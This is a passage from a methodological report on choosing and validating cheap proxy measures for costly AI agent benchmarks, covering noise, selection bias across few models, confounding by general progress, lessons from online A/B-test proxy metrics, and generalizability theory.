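*Signal and Noise* defines a benchmark's signal as the largest difference between any two models' scores, and its noise as the standard deviation of a model's scores over its last few checkpoints (copies saved during training). Both are divided by the average score. Neither predicted decision accuracy (how often small models rank two options in the same order as large models) well on its own, but the ratio of signal to noise had a correlation of 0.791 with it across benchmarks. Small-scale decisions therefore tended to be more reliable on benchmarks where the differences between models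 were large compared with the fluctuations between checkpoints.

This noise differs from the run-to-run noise of an agent. Two checkpoints have slightly different weights, whereas two runs of an agent use the same weights but make different random choices. Heineman and colleagues trained 20 extra models and found that benchmarks whose scores varied more between checkpoints also varied more when they changed the random starting weights or the order of the training data. They didn't test repeated runs of agents, so an evaluator can't use the correlation of 0.791 to judge how well a similar ratio would identify good proxies for an agent benchmark.

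Their definition of signal also needs care with few models, because the largest difference between scores includes noise. In the invented example, running each of the 12 models once on the target would give an expected largest difference of about 23.5 points, or 3.9 times the run-to-run standard deviation of 6. If the 12 models were equally good, the ratio would still be about 3.3. The largest difference also tends to grow with the number of models. For agents, the ICC is a better guide because its calculation subtracts the noise.

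Heineman and colleagues tried three ways of improving the ratio. Replacing the usual score with bits per byte had the largest effect, and it raised decision accuracy on 90% of the benchmarks. In this table, the signal-to-noise ratios are for one-billion-parameter models, while the decision accuracies are for 150-million-parameter models used to choose between datasets for a one-billion-parameter model:

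| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise ratio, usual score | Ratio, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46% | 77% |
| Minerva MATH (harder mathematics) | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51% | 90% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68% | 95% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89% | 92% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73% | 73% |

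The gains are largest on mathematics and programming, where small models rarely get a correct answer. But Heineman and colleagues define decision accuracy using the same kind of score for small and large models. The 90% for Minerva MATH therefore means that the datasets' order by bits per byte stayed mostly the same as the models grew. That order may not match how many problems the large models solved.

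They also removed noisy parts of benchmarks. Using only the 16 MMLU subjects with the highest ratios made decisions 2.6 points more accurate than using the whole benchmark. Using the best six parts of AutoBencher, a set of computer-generated questions, improved accuracy by 5 points. These are example sizes from a curve covering every possible size, so an evaluator who fixed the size in advance might gain less. Some of the removed subjects were probably faulty. Of the 20 MMLU subjects with errors in at least 5% of their questions, half were among the 20 with the lowest ratios.

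Averaging the scores of the last few checkpoints raised decision accuracy by 2.4 points for the average of 30 benchmarks. An evaluator with a finished agent usually has no earlier checkpoints, but can reduce run-to-run noise in a similar way by averaging several runs.

In *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025) tested whether a small model's likelihood score can predict how many questions a large model gets right. As they trained a one-billion-parameter model for longer, its accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, fluctuated and drifted slightly downwards, but its likelihood scores improved smoothly. The accuracy of larger models rose steadily.

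The rBridge method first has a much stronger model write out its reasoning for each problem. It then measures how well the small model predicts that text, giving more weight to the words that the stronger model was most confident about. This reduces the influence of arbitrary choices of layout and wording. In a comparison of 25 datasets for a 1.2-billion-parameter model, rBridge reached a decision accuracy of 80.8%. The best alternative needed at least 100 times as much computing power to match that accuracy. This test used two multiple-choice benchmarks, because harder ones such as MATH500 were too noisy for models of that size.

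Koh and colleagues also used a one-billion-parameter model to predict the accuracy of models with 13 and 32 billion parameters on six benchmarks, with an average error of 1.3 to 1.5 points. The data points are successive stages of the same training, with the small and large models compared at the same stage. Almost any score that improves with training would correlate with accuracy in such data, so the result is weak evidence that the method can rank different models.

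*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* applies a similar idea to expert solutions. A final score records only success or failure, but an expert's solution contains many small decisions, and the small model's probabilities can be scored at each one. With models of 4 to 90 million parameters, the best such score chose between datasets for a one-billion-parameter model as well as ordinary benchmark scores did, using roughly 10,000 times less compute. Agent tasks also contain many decisions, so likelihood scores on recorded expert runs are a natural candidate. But these scores don't measure how well an agent continues after its own mistakes, because expert runs don't contain those mistakes.

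### Tests of precursor skills

An evaluator can also test simple skills that long tasks seem to require. In *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Brown, Du Toit and colleagues built tests of skills such as persistence, dexterity and adaptability. A program generates the tasks, so new ones cost almost nothing to make. One of the tests takes an agent only about ten steps, yet it correlated strongly with many evaluations that take hundreds.

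Their test of adaptability, based on research in child development, correlated with SWE-bench at 0.95. Three other tests correlated at more than 0.8. The abstract omits the number of models, which greatly affects how uncertain these correlations are. The 95% interval around a correlation of 0.95 runs from about 0.42 to almost 1 with five models, from 0.80 to 0.99 with ten, and from 0.88 to 0.98 with 20. The 0.95 is also likely to be partly luck, because it is the highest of several correlations.

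If the correlation of 0.95 isn't due to luck, the models must have differed greatly in ability, because the ceiling on observed correlations implies a target reliability of at least 0.90. Many different tests would correlate well with SWE-bench across such a varied group, including tests of skills that software work doesn't need. To show that adaptability in particular matters, the test would have to predict differences between models of similar general ability.

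Brown and colleagues correctly predicted SWE-bench scores from their tests, but with large error bars. They describe the results as preliminary and want to test more models. Their approach is most attractive for dangerous capabilities, where realistic long tasks are expensive to build as well as to run. It fails if models have all the separate skills but can't combine them, or if the evaluator leaves out an important skill.

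### Questions from non-agentic benchmarks

The last kind of candidate uses ordinary questions that a model answers in one reply. Song and colleagues started with 19 benchmarks of such questions, on subjects including planning, logic, programming and understanding images. Their method, PACE, selects the questions that best predict scores on an agent benchmark. They had results from 14 models on about 44,000 questions. Their four target benchmarks were GAIA, SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Multimodal (which adds bug reports with images) and SWT-Bench (where agents write tests that expose a bug). PACE builds a separate set of 100 questions for each target.

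PACE first calculates two numbers for every question. *Relevance* is the rank correlation, across models, between results on that question and scores on the target. PACE ignores the sign, so a question that only the weaker agents get right is as relevant as one that only the stronger agents get right. *Leverage* measures how much a question contributes to the main differences between models in the whole pool, whatever the target is. PACE finds those differences using singular value decomposition, a standard method that summarises a large table of numbers by a few patterns. A question's leverage is the sum of its squared weights in those patterns.

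PACE then fills some of the 100 places with the most relevant questions and the rest with those that have the highest product of relevance and leverage. It fits a regression to each group and takes a weighted average of the two predictions. To predict which of two models is better, it uses a logistic regression, which turns the differences between their answers into a probability.

Song and colleagues tested PACE by leaving out one model, choosing the questions and fitting the regressions on the other 13, and predicting the score of the model they had left out. They repeated this for all 14 models:

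| Target | Average error (points) | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 5.8 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.1 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.2 | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-Bench | 5.1 | 0.89 | 90% |
| Average | 3.8 | 0.81 | 84% |

The averages are impressive for 100 short questions, but each correlation is uncertain because it is based on only 14 models. For SWE-bench Verified, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.9. The average error on that benchmark is small partly because the models have similar scores. If the errors are roughly normal, the results imply that guessing the average of the other models' scores would have missed by only about 2.7 points.

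Song and colleagues chose the questions again each time they left out a model, so that model's target score had no influence on the choice. This is essential with so many questions and so few models. Lasso, a standard method that selects questions and fits the regression in one step, had an average rank correlation of 0.99 on the models used for fitting but only 0.46 on the models left out.

Some of the results may still slightly overstate the method's accuracy. Song and colleagues tuned the division of the 100 places and the weights of the two predictions by "held-out validation", but they don't explain whether they did this separately for each model they left out. If they chose the settings that worked best across all 14 predictions, the left-out scores influenced the method. Also, 11 of the 14 models are closely related to another model in the group from the same developer, such as Claude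 Opus 4.5 and 4.6, so predicting scores for the first model from a new developer could be harder.

### Noise in PACE's target scores

PACE's target scores come from OpenHands' public leaderboard, which tests language models on software and information-gathering tasks. Song and colleagues report no repeated runs of the targets and no error bars, so nobody can calculate the targets' reliability from their results. The rank correlation of 0.67 on SWE-bench Verified could mean that the proxy is mediocre, or that the proxy is good but the target scores are noisy.

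Bjarnason and colleagues found a median run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points on the same 500 tasks. If the noise was roughly similar here, a prediction equal to a model's true score would still miss its score on one run by about 1.2 points on average, and a second run would miss the first by about 1.7. PACE's error of 2.1 points would then be not much larger than that of a complete second run, at a tiny fraction of the cost.

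Song and colleagues try to allow for noise by *bootstrapping*. They draw tasks from the target at random, with repeats, to create 300 artificial versions of each model's score, and they fit the regressions to all of them. The average rank correlation was 0.81 with this step and 0.66 without it. It is hard to see why bootstrapping helps so much. The artificial scores vary around the observed score, so if a model had an unlucky run, nearly all 300 versions reflect it. Fitting a line to all 300 versions also gives the same result as fitting it to their average, which is almost identical to the observed score.

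The gain may be a side effect of using 300 copies of the data, which makes the regression's penalty on large weights count for less. Bootstrapping has a clearer benefit for comparing pairs of models. Two models with nearly equal scores swap ranks in many of the 300 versions, so the pair has little influence on the prediction. Only repeated target runs would show how far the scores are from the true ones.

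### What PACE measures and costs

For SWE-bench Verified, 63 of the proxy's 100 questions come from two benchmarks about images, VisualWebBench and VisualPuzzles, although the agents' tasks contain only text. Song and colleagues explain that these questions separate the best models most sharply, while nearly all the models can answer the programming questions. Increasing the number of questions from 25 to 500 raised the average rank correlation only from 0.83 to 0.86.

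Both findings suggest that PACE mostly measures general ability, as a composite index of many benchmarks would. Measuring general ability is often enough to rank models, but probably not to identify a model that answers questions well and is unusually bad at working as an agent.

Song and colleagues put the cost at much less than 1% of a full agent evaluation. This is right on average but not for GAIA, the cheapest target. At their prices for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the 100 questions for GAIA cost at least $0.78, or 1.2% of the $63 for the full benchmark.

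The larger omission is the cost of building the proxy. Before PACE can choose 100 questions, every calibration model has to answer the whole pool. At the same prices, running all the questions in the 19 benchmarks would cost about $890 per model, more than a full run of SWE-bench Verified. The four targets would add about $1,270 per model. For 14 models, the total is about $30,000, although PACE's actual pool was smaller than the full benchmarks and many of the models are cheaper than Claude Sonnet 4.5. An evaluator can avoid much of this expense by using published results that include each model's answer to each question.

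Some of this cost will also recur, because Song and colleagues expect the predictions to get worse as new kinds of model appear, and they recommend refreshing the calibration models periodically. They also warn that a developer who knew the 100 questions could train a model to answer them without making it a better agent, so they suggest keeping the questions secret, replacing them from time to time or drawing a new set for each evaluation.

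## Choosing among candidates when few models have been measured

An evaluator can collect dozens of candidate proxies from published benchmarks, but comparing them requires models with target scores, and each model needs at least one target run. The expected observed correlation for one run of proxy B is 0.33. With 12 models, an observed correlation of 0.33 has a 95% interval from about −0.30 to 0.76, and with 24 models the interval narrows to about −0.08 to 0.65. Running the target once on each of the 12 additional models would cost another $114,000 at PaperBench's price.

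### How selection flatters the winner

Having many candidates makes this worse, because the evaluator picks whichever looks best, and some look good by luck. Suppose 20 candidates are unrelated to the target and to each other. With 12 models, the highest of their correlations with the target will still average about 0.55. In the invented example, a perfect proxy's correlation with one target run would also average 0.55, so the best-looking of the 20 unrelated candidates would typically look as good as a perfect proxy. If the evaluator also accepts negative correlations, as Song and colleagues do for single questions, the strongest of the 20 will average about 0.62 in absolute value.

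A good candidate can easily rank below a useless one by chance. Averaging four runs of B gives an expected correlation of 0.42 with one target run. If the evaluator compares that average with 19 useless candidates, B will come first only about a third of the time. Averaging three target runs per model would raise this to about 54%. Cutting the useless candidates from 19 to two helps more and needs no extra runs. B would then come first about 73% of the time, even with one target run per model.

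Real candidates usually resemble each other, and 20 variants of one test are less likely than 20 unrelated tests to include one that correlates strongly by chance. But the chosen candidate's correlation is still too high on average, so the evaluator shouldn't report it as an estimate of how well the proxy will work.

### Limiting the damage

The easiest remedy is for the evaluator to write down a short list of candidates, with a reason for each, before looking at any target scores. The evaluator should also fix the number of runs, the kind of correlation and the rule for choosing in advance, since trying several versions of these amounts to trying more candidates. Zhu (2026) took this approach in *One Capability or Many?*, a study of a public leaderboard, by fixing four hypotheses and their thresholds before the analysis. One hypothesis required a drop of at least 15 percentage points, and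 Zhu reported it as not met because the drop was 14.9.

If the list of candidates has to be long, the evaluator should use cross-validation and repeat the selection in every round. With 20 candidates and 12 models, the evaluator should set one model aside, rank all 20 candidates on the other 11, fit a line for the winner and use it to predict the result for the model set aside, then repeat this for every model. If all the candidates are useless, the predictions will be no better than guessing the average. If the evaluator instead picks the winner once using all 12 models and refits only the line in each round, a useless candidate will still look useful, because each left-out model helped to choose it.

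The result measures how well the selection procedure works, not how good any one candidate is, because the procedure can pick different candidates in different rounds. If it often does, the data can't show which of the leading candidates is best.

Other steps that use the data also belong inside the cross-validation rounds. Zhu summarised the leaderboard's benchmarks by a few factors, and recalculated those factors in each round without the held-out models. Zhu also used an inner cross-validation to choose the regression settings.

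Leaving out one model at a time is too lenient a test when close relatives of that model stay in the data. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) instead leaves out all the models from one of ten developers and predicts their scores from the other nine developers' models. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts each of 27 models using only models released before it, which is closer to how an evaluator would use a proxy. The typical error was 15.6% when the prediction used one of the new model's benchmark scores and 5.0% when it used ten.

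*Shrinkage* moves each candidate's correlation towards the average of all the candidates, and moves uncertain correlations further. Suppose one candidate correlates with the target at 0.75 across 8 models, another at 0.65 across 30 models, and the average candidate at 0.40. If the candidates' true correlations differ moderately (a standard deviation of 0.2 on the Fisher z scale), the 0.75 shrinks to about 0.47 and the 0.65 to about 0.54, so the second candidate is the better choice. When all the candidates have scores on the same 12 models, shrinkage leaves their order unchanged but still gives a more realistic estimate for the top candidate. Under the same assumptions, an observed 0.60 would become about 0.46.

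### Declaring a tie

The evaluator should often conclude that two candidates are tied. To check, the evaluator can calculate both correlations on the same models and put an interval around their difference. Comparing two separate intervals is less precise, because an unlucky target run affects both correlations and its effect partly cancels out in the difference. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses such a paired comparison for two predictors of whether language models fail together. To get the interval, an evaluator can resample the models with replacement many times, recalculating both correlations and recording the difference each time.

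If the evaluator averages four runs of each proxy and three runs of the target, the expected correlations with the target are 0.57 for B and 0.45 for A. If A and B correlate at 0.5 with each other, the interval for the difference between their correlations with the target, measured on 12 models, runs from about −0.4 to 0.7. B would have the higher measured correlation about 68% of the time. The evaluator would need about 320 models to have an 80% chance of showing, at the 5% significance level, that B is better.

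Few evaluators will ever have 320 models with target scores. They can break a tie between candidates on other grounds, such as cost, how closely the tasks resemble the target, or how hard it would be for a developer to train for the test. They can also keep both candidates until they have target scores for more models.

### Which corrections change the order

Target noise lowers every candidate's correlation by the same factor, so correcting for it can't change their order. An evaluator who only wants to rank candidates can skip the correction and avoid the large errors it introduces. This doesn't hold when the candidates' correlations come from different target data. If one candidate's published scores cover models with a single target run and another's cover models with four, their correlations have ceilings of 0.55 and 0.80, and the raw values aren't comparable.

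The right figure for comparing candidates is *proxy quality*, the proxy's correlation with true target scores at the planned number of runs. Correcting for proxy noise can change the candidates' order. Dividing each correlation by the square root of the proxy's reliability corrects for all of that noise and gives 0.60 for A and 0.85 for B, but these values assume unlimited runs, and the evaluator will use a limited number.

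In the earlier comparison with direct runs, A and B had nearly equal quality with one run each (0.57 and 0.60), but B was better with four (0.59 and 0.76). If the evaluator can run only half of B's tasks, B's single-run reliability drops from 0.50 to 0.33 and its quality to 0.49, below A's 0.57. The choice of proxy depends on how many tasks and repeats the evaluator can run on each future model.

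Suppose, for example, that the evaluator calibrated with four runs but plans to use one. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability for each number of runs. To estimate the one-run correlation, the evaluator multiplies the observed correlation by the square root of the one-run reliability divided by the four-run reliability. This factor is √(0.50/0.80), or 0.79, for B and 0.96 for A. In the comparison above, B's expected lead would shrink from 0.57 versus 0.45 to 0.45 versus 0.43.

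### General progress as a confounder

Newer models tend to be better at nearly everything, so almost any two benchmarks correlate across model generations, even if they test unrelated skills. Zhu analysed the scores of 96 model configurations (each one model at one reasoning setting) on 12 benchmarks and found that every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average rank correlation of 0.79. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) combines many benchmarks into one capability scale and finds a rank correlation of 0.88 between that scale and release date across 757 models.

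A benchmark's name is little help in telling a specific relationship from a general one. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by what their developers say they measure. Reasoning benchmarks often correlated as strongly with knowledge benchmarks as with each other. One popular test of social bias ranked models more like the reasoning tests than like the other bias tests.

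Benchmarks may also correlate because they are scored the same way. For tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, Desai and colleagues tried to predict each pair's correlation from whether the two shared a concept and whether they shared a scoring format. Sharing a format had about twice the effect of sharing a concept. When they classified format only by whether a language model did the grading, sharing a concept had no positive effect. They tested no agent benchmarks and didn't remove the effect of general ability, so the size of the effect may not carry over. Still, if a language model grades both the candidate and the target, it's worth checking whether the candidate correlates just as well with an unrelated benchmark graded the same way.

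Some models do better across benchmarks than others of the same age, so release date doesn't fully explain why benchmark scores correlate. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, analysed 19 models with scores on five benchmarks. A single component (the weighted sum of the scores that varies most between models) accounted for 90% of the variance. After subtracting the trend over time from each benchmark, a single component still accounted for 77%, and the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.71.

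### Requiring a candidate to beat a baseline

Release dates are free, so a candidate that predicts the target no better than the date isn't worth paying for. This test is harder to pass than it sounds. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), an agent benchmark, release date alone correlates with the three main scores at 0.50 to 0.57. The leading factor in Zhu's data correlates with date at about 0.71. If date correlated that strongly with the true target scores in the invented example, it would be a better proxy than one run of B or any number of runs of A.

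A general index, such as a model's average score on several other benchmarks, is a stronger baseline. Zhu predicted scores on four benchmarks of paid work and agent tasks, including GDPval and Terminal-Bench, for configurations left out of the fitting:

| Predictor | Share of variance predicted |
|---|---|
| Release timing and scale | 46% |
| Average of the other 11 benchmarks | 77% |
| Three factors from the other 11 benchmarks | 81% |

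A share of 77% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.88, higher than B's true correlation of 0.85, although Zhu's models vary much more than the 12 in the example. The further gain from three factors is small but probably real, since a 95% interval for the reduction in squared error excludes zero. Linear regressions showed this gain, but methods based on decision trees, which predicted less well overall, showed the reverse. The 11 benchmarks also included the other three work benchmarks, so their average isn't a purely academic index.

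The partial correlation shows whether a candidate adds anything to a baseline. It is the correlation between candidate and target after removing the part of each that a straight line on the baseline predicts:

partial correlation = (r_ct − r_cb × r_tb) / √((1 − r_cb²) × (1 − r_tb²))

Here r_ct is the correlation between candidate and target, r_cb between candidate and baseline, and r_tb between target and baseline. Suppose two candidates both correlate at 0.70 with the target, and the target correlates at 0.80 with the baseline. If the first candidate also correlates at 0.80 with the baseline, its partial correlation is (0.70 − 0.64)/0.36, or 0.17, so it adds little to what the baseline already measures. If the second correlates at only 0.50 with the baseline, its partial correlation is 0.58. The second candidate is more likely to show which of two equally strong models is better at the target.

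With 12 models, the 95% interval is about −0.48 to 0.70 for the first candidate and −0.03 to 0.87 for the second. Even a difference this large could be due to chance. An evaluator can get better estimates of r_cb from public leaderboards, because estimating r_cb doesn't require target scores.

The index shouldn't include the candidate or the target. Krakauer subtracted the main component from the five benchmarks that defined it and found that the ten remaining correlations averaged −0.24, with seven of them negative. The subtraction alone would make the average about −0.25, because the five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the component, so what is left of each model's scores must add up to roughly zero. Krakauer takes the negative correlations as evidence that general ability hides competing groups of skills, but an average this low would appear even without such groups. An index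 that contained the candidate would similarly make the candidate's partial correlation look too low.

*Safetywashing* (2024) already applied this check to safety benchmarks by calculating how strongly they correlate with a general capability score and with the computing power used in training.

Another way to test a candidate is to check whether adding it to a baseline improves predictions for held-out models. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) does this with six models, leaving out one at a time. The baseline used a benchmark score and some facts about each task, and it gave a successful attempt a higher predicted probability than a failed one 73.4% of the time. Adding results from a separate set of test questions raised this to 74.4%, while adding measures from the agents' own runs lowered it to 71.5%. The paper concludes that such small changes across six models don't establish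 a reliable advantage.

Whether to remove general progress depends on how the evaluator will use the proxy. An evaluator choosing between models released in the same month needs a proxy that still predicts the capability with general progress removed. For an evaluator following models over several years, general progress is part of what the proxy should measure, and comparing the proxy with release date only shows whether it is worth its cost.

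### Choosing metrics for online experiments

Companies that run websites have had a similar problem for longer. In an *A/B test*, a company shows two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of customers and measures the difference in outcomes, called the treatment effect. The outcome it cares about, such as profit over a year, is slow to measure and noisy, so the company looks for a faster metric whose treatment effects match those on the long-term outcome. Past experiments correspond to the calibration models, and the long-term outcome to the target.

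*Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues, 2023) defines a metric's quality as the correlation between its measured effect and the true effect on the target, which is the same as the proxy quality defined above. Experiments with more customers have less noise, so the best metric depends on the size of the next experiment. As experiments get larger, the best choice can shift from a steady metric that is only loosely related to the target to a noisier one that is more closely related.

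The raw correlation across past experiments is a poor guide to a proxy's quality because each experiment measures both effects on the same customers. If one group contains more heavy shoppers by chance, both clicks and profit will look higher in that group. Tripuraneni and colleagues give a simulated example in which the true effects correlate at 0.2, the errors correlate at 0.7, and the errors have twice the variance of the true effects. The observed correlation would be about 0.53.

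The method starts with a hierarchical model that separates the true variation between past experiments from the noise within them. It then finds the weighted average of several metrics that has the highest quality at the planned sample size. When two metrics are strongly correlated, it doesn't give both high weights.

They tested the method on 307 experiments from a recommendation system, using four-fold cross-validation. In this table, sensitivity is the share of experiments in which the metric showed a significant effect. The proxy score counts the experiments in which metric and target agreed on a significant effect, minus those in which they contradicted each other, scaled to a maximum of 1:

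| Metric | Sensitivity | Proxy score | Estimated quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights adapted to sample size | 0.181 | 0.666 | 0.302 |
| Fixed weights, chosen for proxy score | 0.182 | 0.611 | 0.279 |
| Metric 1 alone | 0.062 | 0.611 | 0.174 |
| Metric 2 alone | 0.368 | 0.222 | 0.258 |
| Metric 3 alone | 0.166 | 0.104 | 0.030 |

The adapted weights had the highest proxy score, even though the method wasn't designed to maximise it. But the results have no error bars, and the lead over fixed weights is small. The adapted weights also had the highest estimated quality, because the method maximises it. Both weighted combinations had higher estimated quality than any single metric, but the fixed weights only tied with Metric 1 on proxy score.

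### When an exact correction worsens the ranking

Removing shared error gives a better estimate of how closely a metric follows the target. But Provenzano (2026) finds in *The Noise Is the Signal* that it can make the ranking of metrics worse, even when the correction is exact.

In an example from Provenzano, with the metrics renamed X and Y here, X's true effects have a covariance of 1.0 with the target's and Y's have 0.8, so X is the better proxy. Shared error adds 1.0 to X's covariance and 0.4 to Y's, so the observed covariances average 2.0 and 1.2, and X leads by 0.8. Subtracting the exact shared error recovers the correct values but reduces X's lead to 0.2.

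The observed covariances also vary by chance because the company has few past experiments. Subtracting a fixed amount doesn't reduce that variation. Suppose the variation gives the difference between the two metrics a standard deviation of 0.4. The uncorrected comparison then puts X first about 98% of the time, and the corrected one does so about 69% of the time. The company would need 16 times as many experiments for the corrected comparison to reach 98%.

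The result depends on X having more shared error. If shared error instead added 0.4 to X's covariance and 1.0 to Y's, the observed covariances would be 1.4 and 1.8, and the uncorrected comparison would wrongly favour Y. More experiments would only increase our confidence in the wrong choice. Earlier researchers worried about this case. For example, customers who click more also tend to buy more, but a misleading headline can raise clicks while lowering sales.

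Provenzano checked which case applied in 262 experiments on one consumer platform, with 69 candidate metrics and profit as the target. Profit's reliability was only 0.104. To keep shared error out of the measure of how well each metric followed profit, Provenzano split each experiment's customers into two halves and compared the metric's effect in one half with the effect on profit in the other. Metrics with more shared error also tended to be better proxies, with a rank correlation of 0.65. But most of the metrics are combinations of the same 14, and for those 14 alone the correlation was 0.50, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.90.

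Provenzano then compared ways of ranking the metrics, first in simulations based on the archive and then on the real experiments. Pair accuracy is the chance of putting two randomly chosen metrics in the right order. For the held-out result, each method ranked the metrics on half of the experiments. The figure is the rank correlation between that ranking and the average effect on profit when each metric favoured a change in the other half:

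| Ranking method | Pair accuracy, simulated | Held-out result, real |
|---|---|---|
| Slope corrected for proxy noise, shared error kept | 0.854 | 0.286 |
| Raw correlation | 0.817 | 0.249 |
| Slope with part of the shared error removed | 0.788 | 0.213 |
| Slope with all of it removed | 0.730 | 0.211 |
| All removed, then divided by the metric's estimated true spread | 0.643 | 0.124 |
| As above, then divided by the target's estimated true spread | 0.421 | 0.126 |

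All the corrections in the simulations used the exact size of the shared error, so their losses don't come from estimating it badly. When Provenzano set the shared error to zero, the raw correlation's pair accuracy fell from 0.817 to 0.602, below every correction except the last, which shows that its advantage had come from the information in the shared error.

The last row illustrates why correcting for target noise is a bad idea in a ranking. The target's true spread is the same for all the metrics, so dividing by it can't reorder them. But the estimate of that spread can be negative or close to zero, which makes the corrected correlation undefined or impossibly large. On the real data, six of the 69 metrics had corrected correlations above 1, and the method in the row above ranked those six highest.

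The simulations also show that an estimate with little bias can still rank candidates poorly. A standard method from medical statistics, which models the true effects and the errors together, estimated the true correlation with an average error of only 0.006, while the raw correlation was too low by 0.187 on average. But the raw correlation had a pair accuracy of 0.819, compared with 0.721 for the medical method, and found 67% of the true top five metrics, compared with about 35%. Random errors affect the ranking more because they differ between candidates, while a bias that is similar for all of them hardly changes their order.

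The evidence from real experiments is weaker. None of the held-out differences from the raw correlation is statistically significant on its own. The best support is that the methods ranked in nearly the same order as in the simulations, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across seven comparisons. The results also show some selection bias, because Provenzano had added 20 of the 69 metrics partly for their high raw correlations. Without those metrics, the raw correlation's held-out result fell from 0.249 to 0.191.

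### What carries over to AI evaluation

AI evaluators can usually avoid shared error by scoring the proxy and the target on separate runs. In an online experiment, researchers can do this only by splitting the customers into separate groups, which makes both measurements noisier.

Separate runs have no shared error to subtract, so they resemble Provenzano's simulation without shared error. In that simulation, dividing by the metric's estimated true spread raised pair accuracy slightly, from 0.602 with the raw correlation to 0.632. The slope corrected for proxy noise did much better, at 0.807. But slopes depend on the proxy's units, so it is unclear whether they would rank benchmarks with different scales equally well.

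Subtracting shared error would probably work worse for AI models than for websites. Provenzano's platform had millions of customers per experiment, enough to estimate the shared error very precisely. An evaluator with 12 models and three runs each would estimate it less precisely, and subtracting that estimate would add its error to the existing noise.

Nobody has shown that shared error is useful for judging proxies for AI evaluations. In an online experiment, it reflects a stable relationship between customers' clicks and their spending. In an agent evaluation, it might reflect a real link, such as an early mistake that ruins the final result, or only an overloaded server. Keeping it would also unfairly favour candidates taken from the target run over those measured separately.

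The warning about small samples applies fully here, and 12 models are far fewer than 262 experiments. A few unusual cases can reduce the effective number further. To estimate that number for each metric, Provenzano takes the experiments' squared distances from the average effect and divides the square of their sum by the sum of their squares. The result for the typical metric was 10, because a handful of experiments dominated. Twelve models with normally distributed proxy scores would give about 5. If 11 models scored 2 points above the average and one scored 22 points below it, the result would be 1.2, and the correlation would depend almost entirely on the weak model. Recalculating the correlation with each model left out in turn would reveal this.

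Tripuraneni and colleagues assume that the next experiment resembles the past ones. They found no strong evidence against this assumption in their own data, but it is harder to defend for AI models, which change from one generation to the next. The best proxy may change with them.

An evaluator who only needs to rank A and B can ignore any bias that affects both equally. When the evaluator is predicting a model's target score or deciding whether it has passed a threshold, the same bias would skew every answer in the same direction.

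## How many runs, tasks and models to pay for

At PaperBench's price, $342,000 buys 36 runs. An evaluator could use them to run 12 models three times each, 36 models once each, or 12 models once in each of three scaffolds. These plans reduce different parts of the error, so the best one depends on what the evaluator wants to know and which part is largest.

### Generalizability theory

In 1972, the psychologist Lee Cronbach and his colleagues published a general method for making such choices, called *generalizability theory*. So far we have divided the variance of target scores into two parts, between models and between runs. Generalizability theory divides it further. Evaluators first name what they are ranking, such as models, and list the changes that should not alter the ranking, such as a new set of tasks or a different scaffold. They then estimate how much variance each change causes,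 and use those estimates to project the reliability of designs that nobody has run yet. Stanford AIMS Lab calls the estimation a G-study and the projection a D-study, short for decision study.

Suppose we are ranking models, and every model attempts the same n tasks in the same m scaffolds. If V stands for variance, then:

reliability = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × task)/n + V(model × scaffold)/m + V(rest)/(n × m)]

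V(model) is the signal: the variance of the models' average scores over all tasks and scaffolds of the relevant kind. V(model × task) is large when models are good at different tasks, so the choice of tasks favors some models over others. Using more tasks averages this out. V(model × scaffold) is large when models do best in different scaffolds, and only using more scaffolds averages that out. V(rest) combines the random variation between attempts with any effect specific to one model on one task in one scaffold. It is divided by the total number of attempts per model.

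The formula leaves out task difficulty and scaffold quality because a hard task or a bad scaffold lowers every model's score without changing the ranking. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) gives a small example from a customer-service benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o passed 73%, 67% and 67% of the same 15 tasks with the best scaffold, and 53%, 47% and 40% with the worst. Switching from the best scaffold to the worst lowered each model's score by at least 20 points but hardly affected the ranking.

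Those 20 points matter a great deal for a threshold decision. *Absolute reliability*, the reliability of the scores themselves, therefore includes the differences between tasks and between scaffolds as error, and it can never be higher than the reliability of the ranking.

In the invented example, the between-model variance of 16 comes from one scaffold, so it mixes lasting differences between models with advantages that depend on that scaffold. Suppose 10 of the 16 is lasting, 6 is model × scaffold variance, and the run-to-run variance is still 36. The tasks are fixed, so we can leave them out. Nine runs of each model in one scaffold have a reliability of 16/(16 + 4), or 0.80, for ranking the models in that scaffold, but 10/(10 + 6 + 4), or 0.50, for ranking them across scaffolds. Three runs in each of three scaffolds would raise the reliability across scaffolds to 10/(10 + 2 + 4), or 0.63,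 with the same number of runs. With one scaffold, even unlimited runs could not raise it above 10/16, which is also 0.63.

### What limits current agent benchmarks

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam et al., 2026) applies this theory to 30,859 rollouts from 22 benchmarks. Nearly all the data come from the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, with 54 models (counting one language model at two reasoning settings as two) and 13 scaffolds. The other 13 benchmarks come from Harbor Index, a collection of 82 difficult tasks from many agent benchmarks.

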